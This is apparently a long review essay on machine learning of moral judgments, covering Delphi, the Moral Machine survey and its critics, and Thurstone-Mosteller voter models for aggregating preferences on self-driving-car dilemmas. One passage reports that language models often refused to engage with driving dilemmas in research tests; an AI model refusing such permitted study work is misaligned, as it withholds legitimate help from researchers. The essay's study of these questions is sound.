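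Talat, Blix and colleagues compare the method to a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Moral questions have no answer like the ox's weight to check the average against, and the average opinion can be a prejudice. In parts of Europe, most people hold hostile views of Roma, which a program trained on their judgments could inherit. The peer-reviewed version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), adds that past majorities accepted slavery and that such views changed because people argued against them. A norm derived from separate answers has no author who can defend it or be held responsible for it, which Talat and colleagues call "populism without democracy".

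A model trained like Delphi estimates how likely each answer is. If it then outputs the most likely one, the result is closer to a plurality vote than to an average. If 55 percent of people would call an action wrong, the output is "it's wrong", exactly as it would be if everyone agreed. This strengthens the objection, because an average would at least reflect some of the disagreement.

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that one can report moral opinions without endorsing them. The staff of the World Values Survey have published people's moral views by country since 1981 without telling anyone to adopt them. Jiang and colleagues say they don't make the further argument needed to treat Delphi's verdicts as binding. Talat and colleagues had also argued that conflicting judgments cannot yield a coherent norm. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers normally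 begin with conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, but they admit that Delphi does not itself resolve conflicts as this method requires.

The second reply succeeds, since it is normal to start from conflicting evidence. The comparison with the survey is weaker, because a survey shows who was asked and how many gave each answer, whereas a user of Delphi saw only the verdict. Jiang and colleagues leave it to future systems to produce a range of opinions. They also used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and some of them worked on a later study that used it to steer software agents away from harmful actions in text games. The predicted opinion determined what a machine did in those uses, so they need the further argument, as does a car that acts on a classifier's output.

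### Putting driving dilemmas to language models

Conitzer and colleagues' reason for avoiding natural language no longer holds. Researchers can now describe a dilemma to a general language model in plain English and often get a usable choice, without first training the model on moral labels. However, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes early tests in which models frequently refused to engage with driving dilemmas from the Moral Machine website. The refusals came from the models' safety training, which may also influence the answers of models that do choose.

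In the largest recent comparison, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 configurations of language models, from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, on written dilemmas. The dilemmas were generated from nine factors, including the ages of the people at risk, their number, and whether they were crossing legally. Standard models received 10,000 dilemmas each, while models that write out extended reasoning before answering received 5,000 because they take longer.

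Takemoto calculated the average effect of changing each factor on the chance that the model spares a group, with everything else held constant. If a model spares a group 70 percent of the time when its members are young and 40 percent when they are old, the effect of age is 0.3. The nine effects form a profile, and the distance between a model's profile and the human one is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences. If a model differs from people by 0.2 on every factor, its distance is √(9 × 0.04) = 0.6.

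Larger models came closer to the human profile. The distance was roughly proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large is about 21 percent closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for only half of the variation between models. Extended reasoning also brought models, especially small ones, closer to people. Large models differed less from one another than small ones did.

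Takemoto describes this as better alignment and more reliable moral judgment, but the study measures agreement with the pooled answers of the website's visitors, and Talat and colleagues' objection applies to that step too. The single number also doesn't show which factors a model differs on, or by how much. A model that matched people on eight factors and differed by 0.6 on the ninth, say by strongly favouring one sex, would have the same distance as the model that was off by 0.2 on all nine. Individual people may also be far from the pooled profile, so a large distance doesn't by itself make a model's choices inhuman.

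The models' release dates made no measurable difference once Takemoto controlled for model size. Nearly all the models in the study came out in 2024 or 2025, however, and Takemoto acknowledges that this period may be too short to show gradual improvement. The sizes of the commercial models are also estimates, because their makers don't publish them.

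## The Moral Machine survey: questions, answers and who was asked

The Moral Machine is a website that opened in June 2016 to collect opinions on what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. Noothigattu and colleagues used its answers in their voting system, and Takemoto compared language models with the human preferences it recorded. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes how the site was designed and what its visitors chose up to December 2017. By then, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions.

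### A session of thirteen dilemmas

A visitor sees two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one it stays on course and in the other it swerves, and each choice kills one group and spares another. For example, staying on course may kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The question is "What should the self-driving car do?", and the visitor clicks the outcome she prefers. She can also open a written description of the characters.

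Each group has one to five characters, which the software picks from 20 types. These include a pregnant woman, a female doctor, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a baby in a stroller, a dog and a cat.

A session has 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 cover six factors, with two dilemmas for each: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number of characters. An age dilemma, for example, sets younger characters against older ones. In every dilemma the software also randomly sets three more factors, which are which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice. At the end, visitors get a summary they can share with friends, showing their choices and the character they spared most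 often.

### The average effect of each factor

Awad and colleagues separated the nine factors using conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each attribute matters from choices between options that differ in several attributes at once. This gave an average effect for each factor, the same measure that Takemoto later used for language models. When one factor was measured, the effects of the others largely cancelled out because the software had randomised them. For instance, young characters were no more likely than old ones to be crossing legally, so a preference for sparing the law-abiding would not appear as a preference for sparing the young.

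The effect of age, measured as the difference between the chances of sparing the young and the old, was 0.49. One group always survives in an age dilemma, so the two chances add up to 1, and visitors spared the younger group about 74.5 percent of the time and the older group about 25.5 percent. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were stronger. Visitors had a moderate preference for people crossing legally. They also favoured women over men, the fit over the less fit and high-status characters over low-status ones. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

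Awad and colleagues also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. The probability that visitors would spare a girl was 0.15 higher than for the adult. The four characters they spared most were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They spared the criminal less often than the dog.

These averages don't show how much individuals disagree. An effect of 0.49 could mean that every visitor spared the young about three times out of four, or that about three quarters of visitors always spared them and the rest never did. Awad and colleagues examined disagreement only by comparing groups, using 492,921 people who had filled in a survey about themselves. They divided these people by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and found that both groups in each division had the same overall preference on all nine factors. For example, men and women both tended to spare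 women, though the tendency was stronger among women.

### Three clusters of countries

The differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and grouped those with similar profiles, which produced three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan and Taiwan along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
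- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also favoured women and fit people unusually strongly, and favoured humans over pets less than respondents in the other clusters did. The clusters hardly differed in how much respondents favoured pedestrians over passengers, or people crossing legally over those crossing illegally.

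Some of this variation correlates with known differences between societies. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally.

The project's website lets anyone look up a country's scores. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses four countries' scores from the site as a standard for testing robots that run on language models. On each factor, a score of 0 marks the country with the weakest preference out of 117, and a score of 1 marks the strongest.

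| Preference | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means only that its visitors cared less about the number of lives saved than those of any other country on the list. They may still have saved the larger group most of the time.

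### Approving of a car and buying it

Before the site opened, three members of its team ran six online surveys of Americans, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016). In one, 76 percent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval of the sacrifice depended on how many pedestrians it would save, and in another survey only 23 percent approved when it would save one.

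The respondents were less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a relative, their median likelihood of buying a car that always protected its passengers was 50 out of 100, compared with 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both to save more people. Another group divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, according to how moral each was, how much they wanted it in other people's cars, and how likely they were to buy it. A car programmed to kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use by other people, but 33 for the respondents' own use.

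Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all behaved in a certain way, but each person is tempted not to. A law is the usual remedy, but it might backfire here, because the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. If self-driving cars prevent most accidents, a law that delays them could cause more deaths than it prevents. Bonnefon and colleagues add that these were reactions to a very new issue and might not last.

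People can sincerely approve of a car they wouldn't buy, just as someone can favour a tax without offering to pay it alone. But people who favour a tax want it to become law, and these respondents mostly did not want the sacrifice to become law. Their average support for legal enforcement was below the midpoint of the scale even when the sacrifice would save ten pedestrians. The Moral Machine asked people only what the car should do in a dilemma, so their answers are an uncertain guide to how they would vote on a rule for all cars.

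### From survey answers to votes

Noothigattu and colleagues nevertheless treated the answers as votes. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each, roughly one session per person. They described each alternative by the number of characters of each of the 20 types, the total number of characters, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally.

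Awad and colleagues had a different purpose. Their nine average effects show policymakers roughly what the public thinks, but don't specify an outcome for any particular crash. They write that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy, and that policymakers should not treat the data as a definitive account of those preferences. Edmond Awad, Sohan Dsouza and Iyad Rahwan co-wrote both papers, so the two don't come from opposing camps.

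Treating the data as votes also requires deciding who the voters are. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the same dataset but fits a single set of preferences to each country and treats 137 countries as the voters. It leaves out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete answers, but a country just above that line has the same weight as one with hundreds of thousands of respondents. If each person gets one vote instead, as in Noothigattu and colleagues' system, the countries with the most respondents have the most influence, and the voters still don't match the world's population.

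### Who answered

Visitors to the Moral Machine selected themselves. Awad and colleagues have demographic details for roughly 586,000 of them. Of these, 27 percent were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college.

Awad and colleagues responded to this worry by reweighting their American respondents to match census data on gender, age, income and education. Suppose men favour sparing women by 0.10 and women by 0.20. A sample that is 70 percent male averages 0.13, and weighting the sexes equally raises that to 0.15. In the real data, reweighting left the direction and order of the effects unchanged, except for the preference between pedestrians and passengers. But reweighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as an interest in online games about fatal crashes.

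Better evidence comes from two critics of the survey, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they gave simplified versions of the dilemmas to American and British samples that roughly matched the two populations, and the results closely resembled the Moral Machine's worldwide effects. A later laboratory experiment with 34 people, Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann's *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, also reproduced most of the original findings, but such a small sample is weak evidence about any population. The Moral Machine's self-selected sample therefore seems to matter less than feared for the general pattern in the United States and Britain, but nobody has shown the same for most of the other countries.

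Awad and colleagues also suggest that their visitors resemble the likely first users of self-driving cars. That would justify using the sample for market research, but many of the people a car might hit will never own one.

Another complaint is that visitors may have clicked without much thought. Noothigattu and colleagues accept this, but believe that combining the models removes much of the noise. It would not remove a bias that many visitors share.

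### Deaths that are certain

In the survey, everyone in the chosen group dies, everyone in the other group lives, and the car recognises each person perfectly. Awad and colleagues admit that these simplifications are technologically unrealistic and say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

Real cars would have to work with probabilities. Suppose staying on course has a 10 percent chance of killing three pedestrians, while swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the only passenger. If both outcomes were certain, a visitor who always saves the larger group would have the car swerve. At these odds, however, swerving leads to 0.5 expected deaths and staying on course to 0.3. An engineer could multiply the number of victims in each group by their chance of dying before applying the voter models. This assumes that people judge risks by expected deaths, which the survey never tested.

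Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm, but they attribute at least some of their limitations to the first version rather than to the approach. This is probably true of the missing probabilities and degrees of harm, since researchers could ask new questions that include risks, though the millions of existing answers would not help much with those questions.

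Some researchers doubt that fatal dilemmas are the right subject to study. In a 2025 press release, AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, the ethicist Veljko Dubljević points out that accidents often stem from low-stakes decisions such as driving slightly too fast. He and his colleagues have tested a method for studying moral judgment in driving, with philosophers as participants, and hope to use the results to train cars. If everyday decisions like these cause most crashes, a car that makes them well will rarely need a rule for deciding whom to harm.

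### Features that perhaps should not count

Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives and who dies. Official German guidelines forbid self-driving cars to distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues reply that they measured these preferences without recommending them, and that a government that ignores the strong preference for sparing children should expect to have to explain itself after a crash. This reply works for a survey, but in a voting system gender and profession affect the outcome unless somebody removes them.

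Bigman and Gray point out that the survey left out race, religion and disability. If visitors had been forced to choose between black and white pedestrians, their combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean they wanted racist cars on the road. Bigman and Gray think the same reasoning applies to gender, age and status. The designers therefore made a moral judgment about which prejudices a car could learn when they chose the characters.

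### No option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray's main objection is that visitors who think gender should not matter cannot say so. They randomly divided their American and British participants into two groups. One group had to say whether cars should be programmed to save men or women, and 87.7 percent chose women. The other group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9 percent did. About 80 percent wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, although the preference for the young is one of the strongest in the Moral Machine data.

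The survey's designers responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). They argue that visitors who thought a car should ignore age could have ignored it in their own choices. If millions had done this, the measured effect of age would have been close to zero. They also argue that Bigman and Gray's wording made the option of treating lives equally too attractive. The first two options mentioned killing, but the third mentioned only equal treatment. An equally accurate wording for the third would have been that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

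Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this complaint. In a second study, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this option for gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. On half the questions, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points between the two studies, so the wording clearly mattered, though it explains only part of the result.

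Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could adjust after a session. There was one slider for each of the nine factors, and the midpoint meant that the factor should not count. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course. It was also the midpoint for social status, although the same visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. The slider responses confirmed the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally.

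The two sides therefore agree more than their exchange suggests. Both sets of data indicate that most people don't want a car to consider gender, fitness or status, and the serious disagreement is about age. The sliders may somewhat exaggerate the preference for the young, because each started at a position the software had estimated from the visitor's forced choices. Bigman and Gray's first wording may exaggerate the preference for equality.

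Even the preferences that respondents agree on are a problem for a voting system. Suppose a car must kill either one man or one woman, and the two cases are otherwise identical. If the averaged model gives women even slightly more weight, the car will save the woman every time, though most of the people whose preferences were averaged may have seen gender as a tiebreaker they would rather not use.

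Treating the man and the woman equally doesn't settle what a car in this position should do. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) therefore distinguishes impartiality, which only rules out considering personal characteristics, from the decision rule the car also needs. The car could choose at random, alternate between swerving and staying on course, or always stay on course. All three rules are impartial, but only random choice gives the man and the woman the same chance in a given crash. When Paulo and colleagues offered these rules in a survey alongside the usual two options, people mostly preferred impartiality, and the most popular impartial rule was to always stay on course.

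A rule of never swerving gives terrible results in some cases. If staying on course would kill a mother and her child, while swerving left would kill only the child and swerving right only the mother, a car following this rule kills both. Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules, so that the car first minimises deaths and then chooses at random between the remaining outcomes.

People can also vote on such rules directly. Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on structural features, such as the number of people in danger and whether the car would have to swerve, while the other's also depended on age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9 percent of the votes.

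## Modelling one person's moral preferences from pairwise choices

Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a formula to each Moral Machine visitor's answers to predict how that visitor would judge crashes the website had not shown them. The formula, called the voter model, assigns a weight to each feature of an outcome and uses the weighted difference between two outcomes to calculate the probability that the visitor prefers one to the other.

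### Utility with random noise

The model is named after Louis Thurstone, a psychologist who published its main idea in 1927, and the statistician Frederick Mosteller. Let *x* be the list of an alternative's features, such as how many men, women and dogs die, and let β be the list of the voter's weights. Then β·*x* is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight.

The voter's utility for *x*, meaning how good or bad she finds it, is this total plus random noise, so it is a draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean β·*x* and variance ½. When she compares *x* with another alternative *z*, she makes a separate draw for each and chooses the alternative with the higher draw. The difference between the two draws is also normally distributed, with mean β·(*x* − *z*) and variance ½ + ½ = 1. The chance that she prefers *x* is therefore Φ(β·(*x* − *z*)), where Φ(*t*) is the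 share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *t*.

Suppose a voter's weights are −1 for each person who dies and −0.5 for each dog. Outcome *x* kills one person and two dogs, so its mean utility is −2. Outcome *z* kills three people, so its mean utility is −3. The difference is 1, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so there is an 84 percent chance that she prefers *x*. If the difference were 0, she would be equally likely to choose either, and if it were 2, she would choose *x* about 98 percent of the time.

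The noise may mean that the voter wavers, or that she has a firm opinion the modeller doesn't know. Noothigattu and colleagues take the second view and treat the probabilities as their own confidence about what the voter prefers. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the two views differ on what to expect when a voter answers the same question twice, since only a voter who wavers should change her answer.

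Because the amount of noise is fixed, the size of the weights reflects how consistently a person chooses. If we double the weights in the example, the voter keeps the same priorities but prefers *x* 98 percent of the time. Large weights may belong to someone who cares intensely about the outcome or to someone who applies a rule without exception, and we can't tell which from the answers.

### Finding the weights

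The modeller sees only the choices and has to work back to the weights. Noothigattu and colleagues use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the voter's actual answers as probable as possible. If she chose *x*₁ over *z*₁, *x*₂ over *z*₂ and so on, the probability of all her answers is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood:

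log Φ(β·(*x*₁ − *z*₁)) + log Φ(β·(*x*₂ − *z*₂)) + …

The function log Φ(*t*) is concave, which means that it never curves upwards. As *t* rises from −1 to 0, 1 and 2, log Φ(*t*) rises from −1.84 to −0.69, −0.17 and −0.02, and each step gains less than the one before. Each term of the log-likelihood applies this function to a quantity that is linear in the weights, so each term is concave, and so is their sum. An algorithm that keeps moving uphill on a concave function can't get stuck on a lower peak, which makes it practical to fit a separate model for each of more than a million voters. This argument depends on the linear form of β·*x*, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that a richer form would need new methods.

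The researchers tested the procedure on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. The main test had 20 voters and 10 features. They gave each voter random weights, generated noisy answers from the formula, and estimated the weights from those answers. They then set up choices among five alternatives and used the Borda count to find each winner twice, once with the true weights and once with the estimated ones. The table shows how often the two winners matched in the main test and when the researchers changed one setting at a time.

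| Simulation | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters instead of 20 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 alternatives instead of 5 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features instead of 10 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Picking one of five alternatives at random would match 20 percent of the time, so the procedure works well when people behave as the formula assumes. But these figures are for the group's choice, and the models of individual voters may be less accurate. Adding voters raised the match rate from 84.3 to 89.3 percent without improving any individual model, presumably because the errors in different voters' models partly cancel out.

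### Fourteen answers for 23 weights

The real data contain far fewer answers per weight than the simulations. With 30 comparisons, the main simulation had three answers per weight, and the simulation with 20 features had 1.5. The Moral Machine's visitors gave about 14 answers each, and the voter model has 23 weights, which is about 0.6 answers per weight. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that this may not be enough for truly accurate voter models. Another problem is that the procedure often has no single solution.

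One cause is that the feature for the total number of characters is the sum of the counts for the 20 types. Suppose one set of weights gives −1 to every type of character and 0 to the total, while another gives 0 to every type and −1 to the total. Both give a group of three a score of −3. Because the two sets give every group the same score, no number of answers would be enough to distinguish them. This doesn't affect the predictions, but it means that the weight for a doctor, by itself, doesn't measure how much the voter values doctors.

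Having too few answers does affect the predictions. Setting aside the redundant total leaves 22 weights, and 14 answers can give information about at most 14 separate combinations of them. Suppose a baby and a homeless person appear in only one of a visitor's dilemmas, in the same group. Only the sum of their two weights then affects the fit, so weights of −3 for the baby and 0 for the homeless person fit her answers exactly as well as −1.5 for each. But if a car must kill either a homeless person or a dog, and the dog's weight is −0.5, the first set favours killing the homeless person and the second favours killing the dog.

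The size of the weights is also a problem. Suppose some set of weights fits all the visitor's answers, meaning that each outcome she chose has a higher mean utility than the one she rejected. Doubling these weights doubles every difference in mean utility and makes every answer more probable. An answer with a probability of 84 percent rises to 98 percent, and tripling the original weights brings it to 99.9 percent. As the weights grow, the probability of every answer approaches 100 percent and the log-likelihood rises towards zero without reaching it, so it has no maximum at any finite weights.

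Most visitors will probably get a model that fits all 14 of their answers. One way to find weights that fit is to solve 14 equations, each setting one difference β·(*x* − *z*) equal to 1. With 22 unknowns, these equations have a solution whenever none of the 14 comparisons is a linear combination of the others. This condition does not depend on which outcomes the visitor chose, so even someone who clicked at random would usually get a perfect fit. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the model has captured anything about a visitor's values.

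Noothigattu and colleagues describe plain maximum likelihood and don't discuss the missing maximum. A computer will still return weights, but they depend on where it started and when it stopped. That could affect the final result, since voters with larger weights have more influence when the system averages the models. A common fix is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. This guarantees a single finite answer, but it assumes that a visitor is close to indifferent about anything her answers don't cover.

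The researchers also didn't measure how well the models predict individual visitors' choices. They explain that they could not repeat their simulated test on the real data because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would choose together. But they could have held back a few of each visitor's answers and tried to predict them.

### Borrowing from other voters

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, ran a test of this kind on Moral Machine data and proposed a better way to deal with the shortage of answers. They assume that people in the same group, such as a country, have broadly similar values. They treat each person's weights as a draw from a distribution shared by the group, and the program estimates that distribution and the individual weights together. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. The shared distribution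 acts as a prior, which is an expectation about a person's weights before she answers any questions.

Suppose, for example, that the average weight for a child's death in a group is −2, and people's weights vary around it with a variance of 1. One woman's answers alone give an estimate of −5, with a variance of 3 because she has answered few questions. The best estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, so the group's average counts three times as much as her own figure. This gives 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × (−5) = −2.75. If she answers more questions, the variance of her own figure shrinks and the best estimate moves towards it. The estimate can no longer be infinite, because the prior makes extreme values improbable.

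Kim and colleagues also reduced the number of weights to learn by replacing the character types with 18 more abstract features. A female doctor, for example, counts as both female and a doctor, so choices about her provide information about other women and other doctors. The shared distribution also records which weights tend to go together. If people who value babies highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, an answer about babies shifts the estimate for pregnant women too.

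To test the model, they selected 10,000 visitors who had finished at least one session. They fitted it to each visitor's first eight answers, in samples of 4 to 128 people, and predicted the remaining five. They compared it with three simpler models. Two gave everyone the same weights, one using the original characters and the other the abstract features. The third gave each person separate weights but shared no information between people, much as Noothigattu and colleagues had done.

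The hierarchical model became steadily more accurate as the sample grew, while the model with fully separate weights did not improve, because other people's answers had no effect on it. Kim and colleagues report gains over all three alternatives, but only in a chart, without stating percentages. Noothigattu and colleagues cite this result as a way to fix their own models.

Using a group's views to fill gaps in what is known about one member can distort a vote. On questions where a person's answers give little evidence of her opinion, her model mostly reflects what other members of her group think. If her real opinion is unusual, the system may count her as supporting the common view. The extent of this distortion depends on who is in her group, which the designers decide.

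Kim and colleagues found some support for the general form of the model in people's response times. In 22,451 judgments by 1,727 American visitors, people took longer over dilemmas where the predicted probability was close to 50 percent. We would expect this if people weigh up the two outcomes and find it hard to decide when the totals are similar.

### Asking the same question again

A noisy model assumes that a person's weights stay the same but allows her answer to the same dilemma to change from one day to the next. It predicts that this will happen mostly when the decision is close. The Moral Machine provides almost no evidence on this, because hardly anyone saw the same dilemma twice.

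Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, collected such evidence for kidney allocation. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers designed three of these to be easy and three to be controversial. They ran two studies and analysed only people who had given at least 300 answers, which left 19 of 30 participants in the first and 52 of 82 in the second.

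In one controversial pair from the second study, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second would gain 20. The first patient also had more elderly relatives to support, but the second had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. Participants chose the first patient 63 percent of the time.

For each pair, the researchers measured stability as the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient she chose more often. It was at least 99 percent for the easy pairs and between 86 and 88 percent for the controversial pairs in the second study, which means that people went against their usual answer to a controversial pair about one time in eight. Stability was higher in the first study, where the only pair that turned out to be really controversial had a stability of about 90 percent. Some participants in the second study split their answers to a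 controversial pair almost evenly, while five of the 52 never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8 to 20 percent of participants reversed their judgment about sacrificing some people to save others.

Haste does not seem to explain the changes. On one controversial pair, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they changed their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept it. Changes were also more frequent when a participant's fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals (the correlation between the gap in totals and stability was 0.43). The method may have produced part of this correlation, because the researchers estimated the weights from answers that included the repeated pairs. The response times don't depend on the weights, and they also suggest that changes are linked to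 difficult choices.

So far this fits the noisy model well. An 86 percent chance of giving one's usual answer corresponds to a difference in utility of about 1.1, only slightly more than in the example of the dogs. But Boerstler and colleagues also argue that the underlying weights change, so that people decide differently from one session to another. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4 percent. They also simulated someone who applies a fixed list of priorities without error, and the models from that person's different sessions agreed on 88.6 percent. They take the lower agreement among real participants as evidence of the change.

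This conclusion is too strong. The simulated person never makes a noisy choice, but a real person with constant weights would still answer some close questions differently each time. This alone would make the models from her sessions disagree more. A fairer benchmark would be a simulated person with constant weights and realistic noise. The small gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others is also misleading, because the models of different people used all their sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and so had much less data. The study therefore probably underestimates how much people agree with themselves. The participants were also few, mostly American, and had no personal stake in the outcome.

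Even if the weights are constant, the noise raises a moral problem. Someone who finds two patients equally deserving may reasonably pick either one, but the choice matters to the patients, as Boerstler and colleagues point out. A forced choice records them as preferring whichever patient they happened to pick that day. Some people would rather leave a close case to chance. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models on kidney dilemmas and found that the models, unlike people, rarely expressed indecision even when they could choose a coin flip.

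Researchers can partly solve this by asking people again. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes learning preferences about kidney allocation from repeated samples over time, so that the results are more likely to reflect deeply held views than passing ones. Repeated sampling reduces the effect of random variation, but modellers learn most about how someone weighs competing factors from close cases, which people answer least reliably, because easy cases that everyone answers the same way hardly narrow down the weights.

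### Thresholds and rules of thumb

The voter model also assumes that a person adds up features linearly, so if a patient's first dependent counts for 1 point, the second must also count for 1 point. To find out whether people think like this, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney and asked them to explain their decisions (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025).

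Some participants did assign points to patients or say which features mattered most to them. But half of the 20 used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Some, for instance, cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A linear model can't represent this because it gives a second dependent the same weight as the first. Many participants also simplified the task by ignoring some features. Four changed their opinions during the interview. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of these six said that more information about the patients might change their minds.

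With 20 participants, these numbers are a poor guide to how common each way of thinking is, and people's explanations of their own decisions may be inaccurate. Still, the interviews reveal changes of opinion that come from reflection, which repeated surveys can't distinguish from noise. A participant who changes her mind this way has learned something, and averaging her earlier and later answers would misrepresent her current opinion.

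Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a two-stage model based on the rules that people had described. The first stage converts each feature into a score. The conversion can include a threshold or diminishing returns, so that one dependent and two dependents might both count for 1 point, and it can also depend on another feature. The second stage adds up each patient's scores and compares the totals. The linear model is a special case in which every score rises in a straight line.

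They tested it on the answers Boerstler and colleagues had collected, leaving out the repeated pairs. For each of 55 participants, they fitted the models to 70 percent of the answers and predicted the rest. They also created five artificial decision-makers who followed rules of thumb from the interviews. The table compares the best-performing version of the two-stage model with a linear model (logistic regression, which uses a slightly different curve from Φ) and a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

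| Model | First study | Second study | Artificial decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model was clearly better than the linear one only for the artificial decision-makers, which were designed to use thresholds and similar rules. For real people the difference was at most one percentage point, much smaller than the variation between participants.

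One reason the linear model did so well, even though half the people interviewed didn't reason linearly, is that it can imitate some rules that look quite different. Suppose someone always decides by the most important of three features, and uses the second, then the third, only to break ties. If each feature is scored 0, 1 or 2, weights of 9, 3 and 1 always give the same choice. A one-point difference in the first feature counts for 9, while the other two add up to at most 8, and the same holds for the second feature over the third. Another reason is that people's answers are noisy, so no model could predict them all, and 90 percent may be close to the limit.

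The two models can still give different descriptions of a person's preferences. For one participant in the first study, the two-stage model was 78 percent accurate and the linear model 76 percent. Both indicated that dependents and alcohol mattered most to this person and past crimes hardly at all. Only the two-stage model also indicated that having any dependents mattered much more than how many there were, and that the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The participant could confirm or reject such a description. Cousins and colleagues think being able to do so matters most in moral decisions, where there is no correct answer to check a model against, but they haven't yet tested whether people understand and trust these descriptions.

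For a voting system that only needs to predict choices, these results favour the simpler linear model. But both models had more than 200 answers per person to learn from, so their accuracy doesn't show how well a linear model predicts the choices of someone who has given only 14 answers.

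## Averaging the models and choosing an outcome

After fitting the weights, Noothigattu and colleagues had about 1.3 million voter models, one for each visitor, but a car with failed brakes has to make a single decision. Their system therefore averages the voter models into one summary model in advance. On the road, the car picks the outcome that this model scores highest.

### One model for everyone

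The summary model's weight for each feature is the plain average of the voters' weights for that feature. If β₁, β₂, …, β_N are the weight lists of *N* voters, the summary model's list is

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / *N*

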